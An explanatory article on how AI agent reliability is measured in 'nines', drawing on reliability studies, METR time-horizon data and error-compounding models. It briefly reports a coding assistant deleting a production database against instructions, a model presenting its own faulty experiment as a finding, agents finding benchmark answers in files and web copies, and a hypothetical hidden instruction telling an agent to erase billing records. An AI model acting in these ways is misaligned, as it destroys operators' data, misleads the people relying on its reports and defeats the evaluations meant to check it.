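# The economics of extra nines of reliability in deploying AI agents

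## What a "nine" of reliability measures

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as editing code, changing database records, sending messages or buying things. Its reliability is the probability that it completes a task of a stated kind correctly under stated conditions. Engineers count high reliability in "nines". An agent that completes 90 percent of its tasks correctly has one nine, one that completes 99 percent has two, and one that completes 99.9 percent has three. Firms can give agents at these levels quite different work and earn different amounts from them, even though the success rates look close together. The economics of extra nines covers what each further nine is worth to the firm that runs the agent and what it costs to achieve.

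Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, compares an agent to an employee or intern one might hire. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes this comparison but prefers a different definition. For reliability, the important feature is that an agent acts. Its mistakes may change something directly, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody relies on it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a global Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the burden of checking its work.

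### Checked and unattended deployment

In a checked deployment, a person reviews the agent's output before it takes effect. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes two examples. At the electricity company Duke Energy, agents coordinate the simulations used in grid planning, but engineers review the results and decide what to do. At DBS Bank, 70 to 80 specialized agents work in sequence to draft a credit memo, and people remain responsible for the final analysis.

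In an unattended deployment, the agent's output takes effect without human review. The agent sends the refund or merges the code, and people discover any mistake only afterward. Firms can also combine the two arrangements by having the agent escalate some cases to a person and finish the rest alone.

The consequences of a given success rate depend on whether someone checks the agent's work. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 refund requests and gets 99 percent right. If a clerk checks every one, the firm pays for 10,000 reviews, and the clerk has a chance to stop the 100 bad refunds. If nobody checks, the firm saves the cost of review, but all 100 bad refunds go out.

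It can be hard for outsiders to tell which arrangement a company is using. Tesla began its driverless taxi service with safety monitors in the passenger seats and later removed them from some cars. By July 2026 it counted more than 380,000 unsupervised miles, according to a transcript of that month's earnings call (AllMind, 2026). The monitors are only loosely comparable to checked deployment, because they step in when something goes wrong and do not approve each turn in advance. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy warned that cars with nobody at the wheel may still have remote operators: "we haven't actually removed the person". He was referring to the driverless-taxi company Waymo, but added that he did not know the specifics of how it runs its service.

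### Counting nines

Each additional nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. If p is the success rate, the number of nines is

$$n = -\log_{10}(1 - p)$$

so that p = 0.99 gives 2 and p = 0.999 gives 3. For an agent that does 200 tasks a day, the first four nines look like this:

| Success rate | Nines | Failures per 10,000 tasks | Failures at 200 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1,000 | 20 a day |
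| 99% | 2 | 100 | 2 a day |
| 99.9% | 3 | 10 | 1 every 5 days |
| 99.99% | 4 | 1 | 1 every 50 days |

Successive steps add 9, then 0.9, then 0.09 percentage points to the success rate, so a chart of success rates flattens near the top and makes late progress look negligible. The last column better shows what changes for the firm. It needs someone on hand to deal with 20 failures a day, but not with one every 50 days.

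Companies that run large computer systems commonly count reliability in nines. Google's *Service Level Objectives* calls 99 percent availability "2 nines" and 99.999 percent "5 nines". It also calls 99.95 percent "three and a half nines", a convention based on the digits that is slightly higher than the formula gives. Going from 99.9 to 99.95 percent halves the failures, which adds 0.3 of a nine by the formula.

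### What the rate counts

A success rate needs a stated denominator to be meaningful. "99 percent reliable" could refer to steps, tasks, hours or miles, and each would be a different claim about the same machine.

Suppose an agent's tasks take ten steps each, every step has a 99 percent chance of success, errors at different steps are independent, and a single error makes the task fail. The chance that a task succeeds is then 0.99^10, or about 0.904, so the agent has two nines of reliability per step but only one per task. Over 10,000 tasks, it takes 100,000 steps and gets about 1,000 of them wrong. Those errors cause about 956 tasks to fail, because some tasks contain more than one error. A vendor can therefore correctly report 99 percent reliability per step while a customer sees about 90 percent of tasks succeed. For 99 percent of tasks to succeed, each step would need to be about 99.9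 percent reliable, and longer tasks would need even higher reliability per step.

The number of nines for the same driving record also depends on the unit of distance or time. In the interview with Karpathy, Patel put the human rate of driving mistakes at one every 400,000 miles or every seven years. The two figures agree only for someone who drives 57,000 miles a year, so they are better as an illustration than as a measurement. This driver has less than one nine when measured by the year, since six years in seven (86 percent) pass without a mistake, but 5.6 nines by the mile and 8.8 by the metre.

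How often mistakes occur also depends on how fast the work is done. A clerk who handles 20 cases a day at 99.9 percent reliability makes a mistake about every 50 working days. An agent with the same reliability that handles 2,000 cases a day makes about two mistakes a day. Patel pointed out that a coding agent that broke an important system only once in seven years' worth of output would do so in much less than seven years, because it writes code constantly.

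The denominator of a reliability target depends on the system. A website with a 99.99 percent uptime target may be down for 52.56 minutes a year. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that the company instead measures the share of requests that succeed, because some part of its worldwide system is nearly always up. In its example, a service with 2.5 million requests a day and the same 99.99 percent target may fail 250 of them daily. Rabanser and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which is nine nines per flight hour, counting only catastrophic errors.

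Some widely heard reliability figures have no denominator. On the July 2026 call, Elon Musk said that a robotaxi should ideally be 99.999999 percent reliable, which is eight nines, but he did not say whether he was counting miles, trips or something else. That standard would allow one failure in 100 million miles if measured per mile, or one in a billion miles if measured per ten-mile trip.

The mix of tasks can change a success rate just as much. A customer-service agent that correctly settles 99.9 percent of routine requests and 80 percent of disputes would succeed 98.9 percent of the time if disputes made up 5 percent of its work. If disputes rose to half its work, its success rate would fall to 90 percent, a loss of nearly one nine with no change to its software. A score of 99 percent on a test set therefore tells a buyer what to expect only if the buyer's own work resembles the test.

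A reliability figure also depends on what counts as success. If an agent cancels the right subscription but shows one customer another customer's address along the way, a test that checks only the subscription records a success. Rabanser and colleagues score such breaches separately from task completion. They object to the usual average success rate partly because it gives a harmless formatting error the same weight as the deletion of files.

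### The "march of nines"

Karpathy used the phrase "march of nines" in the 2025 interview to explain why self-driving cars took so long. He recalled a perfect ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car, in about 2014, which made him think the product was close. He now says that a demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has only the first nine, and that the second, third, fourth and fifth are still to come. He said that "every single nine is the same amount of work", and that his team got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years at Tesla.

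People at Tesla used the phrase before the interview, while Karpathy worked there. On the company's earnings call of July 22, 2020, Musk predicted "a long March of Nines" for self-driving, with a massive amount of work for each order of magnitude of reliability (Rev, 2020). Six years later, he still described the march as about the only thing holding back the growth of Tesla's robotaxis.

Karpathy extended the idea to other software. He argued that the gap between demonstration and product is widest where failure does great harm, and he included production software along with cars. One mistake in production software can open a security hole and leak the personal data of millions of people. He excluded casual programming with AI, where little depends on the result. Patel suggested that progress might be faster this time because much of the decade in self-driving went into basic perception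 and common sense, which today's models already have. Moving an agent into a new line of work might then resemble taking a finished car to a new city. Karpathy only partly agreed. He said he did not know how much of this the models really provide without further work, and that they still had many gaps.

If each nine takes the same amount of work, as Karpathy claims, the cost of preventing one failure rises tenfold with every nine. Per 10,000 tasks, going from one nine to two prevents 900 failures, the next nine prevents 90, and the one after that prevents 9. A firm will keep paying only if the remaining failures are expensive or higher reliability makes the agent usable for new work. Karpathy was speaking from experience and gave neither data nor a unit for counting failures, so whether each nine costs the same is still an empirical question.

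### Reliability, robustness and serious harm

The number of nines describes how often an agent succeeds under stated conditions. People can easily confuse it with two other properties, but an agent can have many nines without having either.

If a telephone company tests an agent on 10,000 customers who write "cancel my subscription", and the agent cancels 9,900 of the subscriptions correctly, its reliability on that request is 99 percent.

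Robustness is the ability to maintain performance when inputs, tools or surroundings change. Suppose the customers write "end my plan" instead, a rewording Rabanser and colleagues use as an example, and the agent now gets 9,000 right. They would score its robustness to rewording as the new success rate divided by the old one, capped at 1, which here is 0.90 divided by 0.99, or 0.91. But failures have risen from 100 to 1,000, so the agent has lost a full nine. Someone interested in nines should therefore compare failure rates as well as success rates. Rabanser and colleagues apply similar tests to the agent's surroundings, for instance by changing date formats or making a tool time out.

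Safety-relevant robustness means avoiding serious or irreversible harm in rare, unfamiliar or hostile conditions. Suppose a stranger hides an instruction in a customer's message telling the telephone company's agent to erase the billing records. An agent with this property leaves the records alone, even if it fails to cancel the customer's subscription. Agents can also delete data without an attacker's involvement. In one incident that Rabanser and colleagues list, a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

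They use "reliability" broadly, to cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, but by "safety" they mean only that failures stay limited in severity. Their study doesn't cover deliberate attacks or whether an agent has the right values. They also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent.

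A count of failures also leaves out how serious each one is. Suppose one agent fails 100 times in 10,000 tasks, each time by leaving a form half filled in. Another fails 10 times in 10,000. Nine of those failures are harmless, but the other wipes a customer database. The second agent has an extra nine, but many firms would still be wise to choose the first.

Two questions remain about spending money to make agents more reliable. The first is how much the extra nines earn, given that each prevents fewer failures than the last. The second is whether the spending also reduces the risk of rare, severe failures or mostly prevents the frequent, inexpensive ones that customers notice.

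## How reliable agents are now, beyond their average success rate

Suppose two agents each handle 10,000 refund requests and get 90 percent of them right. One fails on exactly the requests that involve two currencies, a tenth of the total. The other fails at random. A firm that has noticed the currency problem can send those 1,000 requests to a clerk and leave the other 9,000 to the agent unattended, with no bad refunds. The firm can't predict which requests the second agent will get wrong, so it must either review all 10,000 refunds or accept 1,000 bad ones. Both agents have one nine of reliability, but the first needs only a tenth as much review once the firm knows its fault.

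One commercial advantage of random failures is that trying again may work. If automated tests can separate good code from bad, a firm can rerun a coding agent until its code passes. Rerunning doesn't help if the agent always fails on that kind of program.

### Repeated attempts

Researchers capture this difference with two quantities. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

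$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k$$

If each attempt independently has a 90 percent chance of success, pass@5 is 99.999 percent and pass^5 is 59 percent. For the agent with the currency fault, both are 90 percent, because it succeeds on the same 90 percent of tasks every time.

Suppose a firm has an agent write the same 100 reports every week for five weeks. At 90 percent reliability, about 50 of the 500 reports will be wrong, whether the agent fails on the same reports each week or at random. If the failures repeat, they affect the same 10 reports, whose readers soon learn to distrust them. If they are random, about 41 of the 100 reports will be wrong at least once. The agent would need a success rate of 97.9 percent per attempt to bring that number down to 10.

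A high pass@5 is useful only if the firm can pick out the good attempt. Without a test for this, it could run the agent five times and take the majority answer. If the errors were independent, at least three of the five answers would be right 99.1 percent of the time, but errors often aren't independent. In *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, the data vendor Toloka found that on routine office tasks, a retry tends to produce the same wrong answer. It also found that models from rival companies fail the same tasks in the same way, so asking a second model may not help much either.

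### Measuring how agents fail

Rabanser and colleagues devised twelve measures of how agents behave, each scored from 0 to 1, and grouped them into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Consistency means getting the same outcome when the same task is run again. If an agent attempts each of T tasks several times and succeeds on task t in a share p̂ₜ of its attempts, its outcome consistency is

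$$C_{\text{out}} = \text{the mean of } (2\hat{p}_t-1)^2 \text{ over all } T \text{ tasks}$$

A task contributes 1 to the score if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. The agent with the currency fault scores 1, and the agent that fails at random on a tenth of its attempts scores 0.64 over many runs. Other measures compare the actions an agent takes on different runs, their order, and the cost of each run. Some uses, such as brainstorming, benefit from variety.

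The authors measure robustness by the ratio of success rates from the subscription example, which they calculate separately for reworded instructions, new data and tool formats, and tool failures.

Predictability depends on how confident the agent says it is. After each task, the authors ask it for a confidence score, which they convert to a number c between 0 and 1, and compare this with the result y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Calibration measures whether tasks with 80 percent confidence succeed about 80 percent of the time. To calculate it, the authors sort N tasks into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with its success rate:

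$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1-\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_b-\bar{c}_b\bigr|$$

where bin b contains n_b tasks. Discrimination is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. Random confidence scores would give 0.5. The Brier score reflects both properties, and the authors use it as their overall measure of predictability:

$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

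For a firm that wants to escalate doubtful cases, discrimination matters more than calibration. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of its tasks and reports 90 percent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the firm choose which tasks to escalate. If the firm escalates 1,000 of 10,000 tasks, it will catch only about 100 of the 1,000 failures. With perfect discrimination, meaning the agent is always less confident on tasks it fails than on tasks it succeeds on, the same number of escalations would catch every failure.

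The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm the breach could do:

$$R_{\text{saf}} = 1-(1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}})$$

S_comp is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rules. S_harm is 1 minus the average severity of the worst breach in each task where it does break one. A low-severity breach counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. In customer-service tests reported on Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, that model, which Anthropic released in March 2024, broke a rule in 64 percent of tasks, with an average severity of 0.70. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 0.45, and subtracting that from 1 gives a safety score of 0.55.

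The overall score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. It is separate from the success rate, so an agent can score fairly well while failing most of its tasks.

### What the study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps, and an answer counts only if it matches the correct one. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the agent succeeds if it leaves the booking database in the correct state. The researchers used 26 of its airline tasks because others had found errors in the remaining 24.

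Each agent attempted every task five times. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, also wrote five new versions of each instruction in the way people type, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Separate runs included deliberate faults, such as timeouts, in 20 percent of tool calls, or changed formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". GPT-4o also judged from the records of each run whether the agent had broken rules, for instance by refunding too much or failing to verify a customer's identity.

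Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the scores. The table compares the oldest model in the study with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The figures are averages over the two benchmarks.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 16.7% | 71.1% |
| Overall score | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| – same outcome | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| – similar cost | 0.70 | 0.72 |
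| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| – calibration | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| – discrimination | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| – reworded instructions | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Safety | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| – tasks without a breach | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| – mildness of breaches | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The success rate more than quadrupled, while the overall score rose by 0.15. About 90% of that rise came from predictability, and consistency did not improve. The authors conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability produced only small gains in reliability, which they define broadly.

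Part of the contrast comes from how the score is calculated. Claude 3 Haiku repeats its outcomes more often than GPT-5.5 largely because it keeps failing the same tasks, and almost any customer would still prefer GPT-5.5. The top three agents in Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* ranking succeed on only 34.7, 20.0 and 28.1 percent of tasks. The oldest model also had a high robustness score from the start, which left little room for improvement.

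Comparisons between strong models avoid most of this problem, and they also show reliability improving less than accuracy. The newest models in the study were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the versions before them. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it a consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. The paper suggests that τ-bench's limited set of actions makes consistent behavior easier, whereas an agent on the open web can go wrong in many more ways.

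Inconsistency also makes costs harder to plan. GPT-5.5 averages 0.72 for how similar its costs are across runs, which means that the time and money spent on a task typically vary by about a third of their mean from run to run. Agents also tend to take similar actions each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right.

#### Confidence

Calibration improved the most of the reliability measures in the table, but some of that improvement would have happened even if the models had learned nothing about their own limits. An agent that claimed to be certain on every task would have a calibration score equal to its success rate, so its score would rise as it completed more tasks. GPT-5.5 had a calibration score of 0.89 and a success rate of 71.1 percent, so higher success rates explain only part of the gain.

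Discrimination improved less reliably. The most accurate of the 15 agents succeeded on 80.0 percent of tasks but scored only 0.54 on discrimination, barely better than chance. GPT-5.5's predictability score on τ-bench was 0.84, the same score an agent with its success rate would get by reporting 80 percent confidence on every task. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether agents could raise their success rates by setting aside the tasks they were least confident about. Most could to some extent on GAIA, but on τ-bench only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could, and the benefit was modest. An airline therefore could not rely on most of these agents to choose which refunds a clerk should review.

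#### Changed conditions and broken rules

Most agents coped well with tool failures and new formats, but the tool-failure test was fairly gentle. In the published pseudocode, the testing software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with success chances of 30, 50 and 70 percent. Only about a tenth of faults remain after all three retries (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105). Since 20 percent of calls hit a fault, agents would have faced a lasting failure in only about 2 percent of calls.

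Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning lowered success more. Robustness scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, so the worst-affected agent lost about a quarter of its successes. The drop was larger on GAIA, where a small misreading can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search.

Newer models broke far fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common breach on τ-bench, which is a problem for anyone who wants an agent to issue refunds unattended. The remaining breaches were not clearly milder, as the mildness score rose only from 0.40 to 0.45. GPT-5.5 committed so few breaches that its average severity is based on only a few cases.

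#### Limits of the study

The paper acknowledges that its two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. It also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, the software that gives the model its tools and feeds the results back to it. A different scaffold could produce a different pattern of failures. The tests set temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero for models where it was adjustable, so these agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. The safety scores depend on an AI judge that can make mistakes.

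Consistency was also hard to measure. An earlier version of the study used a formula that scored every task with mixed results as zero, and the authors corrected it after four readers pointed this out. They also found that agents could sometimes reach the answers to GAIA questions, either in a file on the test computer or on websites with copies of the benchmark, and they blocked both routes before publishing the final results. Five attempts per task is still a small sample. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would average 0.2 on outcome consistency over five attempts, although its true score is 0.

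### Newer models and real work

The newest model in the study dates from May 2026. Since then Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google has released Gemini 4. Tests of these models mostly report success rates or rankings, so they reveal little about whether the remaining failures have become easier to predict.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best score rose from 2.5 percent to 16.1 percent in eight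 months, and that Fable 5 had the highest. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent, although it had succeeded on 79.5 percent of the airline tasks in τ-bench.

Newer models still have trouble with routine office work. The software company Zapier tests agents in small simulated businesses and grades them only on the data they leave behind. On Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, GPT-6.2 Astra has the best score for human-resources tasks, at 43.33 percent. A model with a high overall rank can also be much worse at some kinds of work than others. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked the same model first across 206 specialist tasks but found it bad at software engineering.

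In November, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own staff's work. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Epoch had published similar tests a month earlier. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models work from five categories of Epoch's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the results against the same requirements they would use for a person, and a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

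The models met about two-thirds of the requirements, but that figure is not a success rate, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgment. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced one too cluttered to read easily, despite having many examples to follow.

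One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes would have been harder to spot. While running a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set the models' output limit too low, and 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Anyone who read only its conclusions would have had no warning that the experiment was faulty.

Epoch dropped one task from the tests because AI had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try "most of the time", and Epoch now partly automates that step. That success rate would usually be too low for unattended use.

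### Whether better models make these measures redundant

One objection to measuring these properties separately is that a sufficiently capable agent would do well on all of them anyway. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it can correctly report complete confidence every time.

The formula largely supports this objection for consistency, because an agent that almost always succeeds has little room to be inconsistent. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of attempts can have an outcome consistency anywhere from 0.64 to 1. The lowest possible score rises to 0.96 at a 99 percent success rate and 0.996 at 99.9 percent.

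Rabanser and colleagues reply that the objection holds only close to perfect accuracy, and that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks. They expect this to continue, because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until agents are close to perfect accuracy, two with the same success rate can differ in ways that matter to a firm, as the two refund agents do.

Their reply is strongest for predictability and severity, which still matter even when an agent has several nines of reliability. An agent with 99.9 percent reliability fails 10 times in 10,000 tasks. If its confidence is low on those 10 and high on the rest, a clerk can catch every failure by reviewing only those 10. If its confidence is uninformative, the clerk would have to review all 10,000 to be sure of catching them. The success rate also doesn't show whether the 10 failures are misspelled names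 or deleted accounts.

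## How errors add up over long tasks

Longer work gives an agent more chances to go wrong, so an agent with two nines on short jobs may have less than one on long ones. The earlier ten-step example assumed that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task. On those assumptions the chances of getting each step right multiply, so an agent that succeeds at each step with probability p completes a task of n steps with probability

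$$S = p^n$$

If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, the success rate for the whole task falls from about 90 percent over ten steps to 37 percent over a hundred and 0.004 percent over a thousand. When failures are rare, the task's failure rate is roughly the failure rate of each step multiplied by the number of steps. A task ten times as long therefore needs about one more nine of reliability per step to stay equally reliable. For 90 percent of tasks to succeed, each step must be about 99.9 percent reliable if there are 100 steps, and 99.99 percent if there are 1,000.

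If an agent notices and repairs nine in ten of its own errors, its effective failure rate per step falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. Retries, or a person checking partway through, can also stop an error from ruining the task.

### Time horizons and half-lives

Real tasks rarely come with a count of steps. METR, a research nonprofit, instead measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

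METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR hires professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to human completion time. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the agent's working time, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR counts 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so adding up separate jobs doesn't lengthen the horizon.

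Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of how success falls as tasks get longer. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, counted in human time. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. It is the step formula with minutes in place of steps, and it gives each agent a half-life, like a radioactive element. If T₅₀ is the 50 percent horizon, the success rate on a task of length t is

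$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,t/T_{50}}$$

so doubling a task's length squares the success rate. Setting S(t) equal to a required success rate p and taking logarithms gives the horizon at that rate:

$$T_p = \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\,T_{50}$$

The table applies this to an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours. The last two columns show how long the agent's successors would take to reach a 16-hour horizon at the higher success rate, if horizons at every success rate keep doubling at the same pace.

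| Success rate | Share of 50% horizon | Horizon | Wait at 7 months per doubling | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16 hours | – | – |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 5.2 hours | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 2.4 hours | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 14 minutes | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 1.4 minutes | 66 months | 34 months |

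(One version of Ord's paper misprints the last ratio as 1/70.)

Each nine after the first divides the horizon by about ten. Making up a factor of ten takes 3.3 doublings, which is 23 months at the seven-month doubling time METR reported in 2025 and 12 months at the 3.6 months reported in November 2026. The equal wait for each nine resembles Karpathy's claim that every nine takes the same amount of work, but it depends on steady exponential progress, which the past record can't guarantee. Moss (2026) fitted four models of progress to METR's data in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. The models fit the past about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly.

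### Whether the failure rate is constant

Ord's model predicts an 80 percent horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50 percent horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best performer in METR's original study, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The fit was worse for GPT-5. Figures in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put its 50 percent horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80 percent horizon at 25 minutes, whereas Ord's model predicts 44 minutes at 80 percent.

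This is a weak test, because METR doesn't estimate the two horizons separately. It fits one curve with two parameters and derives both from it (METR, January 2026 note). An agent that improves on very hard tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80 percent horizon, even if it does no worse on easy ones.

#### Recovery from errors

Ord took the rough fit as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly from mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20 percent of the time at 12 hours. They may have been better at correcting mistakes, but Ord noted that the pattern could also arise because the data combine people of different ability.

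*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes tests in which earlier mistakes made later ones more likely when models answered without reasoning first. Qwen3, an open-weight model, stayed relatively stable through turn 100 when allowed to reason. Asking a model to reconsider its answer doesn't always help, because it may replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

#### A falling failure rate

The main rival to the constant-hazard model uses a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter κ:

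$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,(t/T_{50})^{\kappa}}$$

A κ of 1 gives Ord's model, while a smaller κ means the risk per minute falls as the task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites fitted values of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Ord accepted this evidence in 2026 and wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate".

A falling hazard raises the success rate on tasks longer than the 50 percent horizon, but it hurts a firm that wants several nines, because more of the failures come early. At κ = 0.6, the agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on 35 percent of 32-hour tasks instead of 25 percent. But its 99 percent horizon would be only 50 seconds, compared with 14 minutes in Ord's model, and each further nine would take 5.5 doublings instead of 3.3.

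Zhao shows, however, that these curves can't establish whether the hazard falls during a task, because they compare different tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours. The agent would succeed on 72 percent of one-hour tasks, 56 percent of two-hour tasks and 25 percent of ten-hour tasks. The hourly risk of failure within each task is constant, but reading these figures as a single survival curve would make it appear to fall from 28 percent in the first hour to 7 percent in the tenth. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

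#### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

Tasks of similar length differ greatly in how often a model succeeds at them. METR looked at GPT-5's results over six runs of each task that takes a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin flip, all six would have agreed on only about 3 percent of tasks.

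Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. In 83 percent of cases, a model's repeated runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed. The researchers would have expected this in about 60 percent of cases if a model's chance of success depended only on the task's length.

Ord's formula gives GPT-5 a 99 percent horizon of only 2 minutes, but a firm could safely assign it some two-hour tasks if it knew which ones GPT-5 does reliably. Six successes on a task aren't enough to show that, since an agent with an 80 percent chance of success would pass all six runs 26 percent of the time. On the longest tasks, reliable success is much rarer than occasional success. Of the 19 tasks in METR's suite that would take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once but only four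 reliably, as Ajeya Cotra of METR reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

#### Harder steps in longer tasks

Repeated runs can also help show how risk changes within a task. If the hazard is constant, doing a task correctly four times in a row is as hard as doing one task four times as long, so requiring four successes should cut the 50 percent horizon to a quarter. An analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites found that the horizon fell by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's model, this implies that the hazard rises during a task, the opposite of what the Weibull fits seemed to show.

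That conclusion assumes that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested a similar assumption on a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, using chains of simple arithmetic. Each 24-step chain was the first half of a 48-step chain. The model attempted 100 chains of each length, eight times each. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 when 24 more steps followed.

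The step formula would have greatly overestimated success here. Squaring the short chain's 87 percent success rate gives a prediction of 76 percent for the full 48 steps, but the model's success rate had already fallen to 72 percent by the halfway point. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to cause most of the drop. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, lost even more accuracy when Zhao doubled its chains from 48 to 96 steps. Arithmetic chains are very different from office work, but the result is a reason not to predict an agent's performance on long tasks from tests on short ones.

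Nobody has yet shown whether the risk of failure rises or falls during an ordinary task. Ord's ratios are still a useful baseline if a firm treats them as rough estimates and measures reliability on its own work.

### Why METR publishes no 99 percent horizon

METR gives reasons for stopping at 80 percent. A 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and harder to time people on. A few faulty tasks could also distort the result. If 1 percent of tasks are impossible because of a setup mistake, even a perfect agent can't score above 99 percent.

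The choice of curve also matters much more at 99 percent reliability. Extending the curve that passes through GPT-5's 50 and 80 percent horizons gives a 99 percent horizon of about half a minute. Ord's model, which uses only the 50 percent horizon, gives 2 minutes, about four times as long. Neither estimate has been tested at that level of reliability.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. In its original study, they doubled every 212 and 213 days, respectively. But we can't work out how long the 99 percent horizon is today from its growth rate alone.

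### What a minute of human time measures

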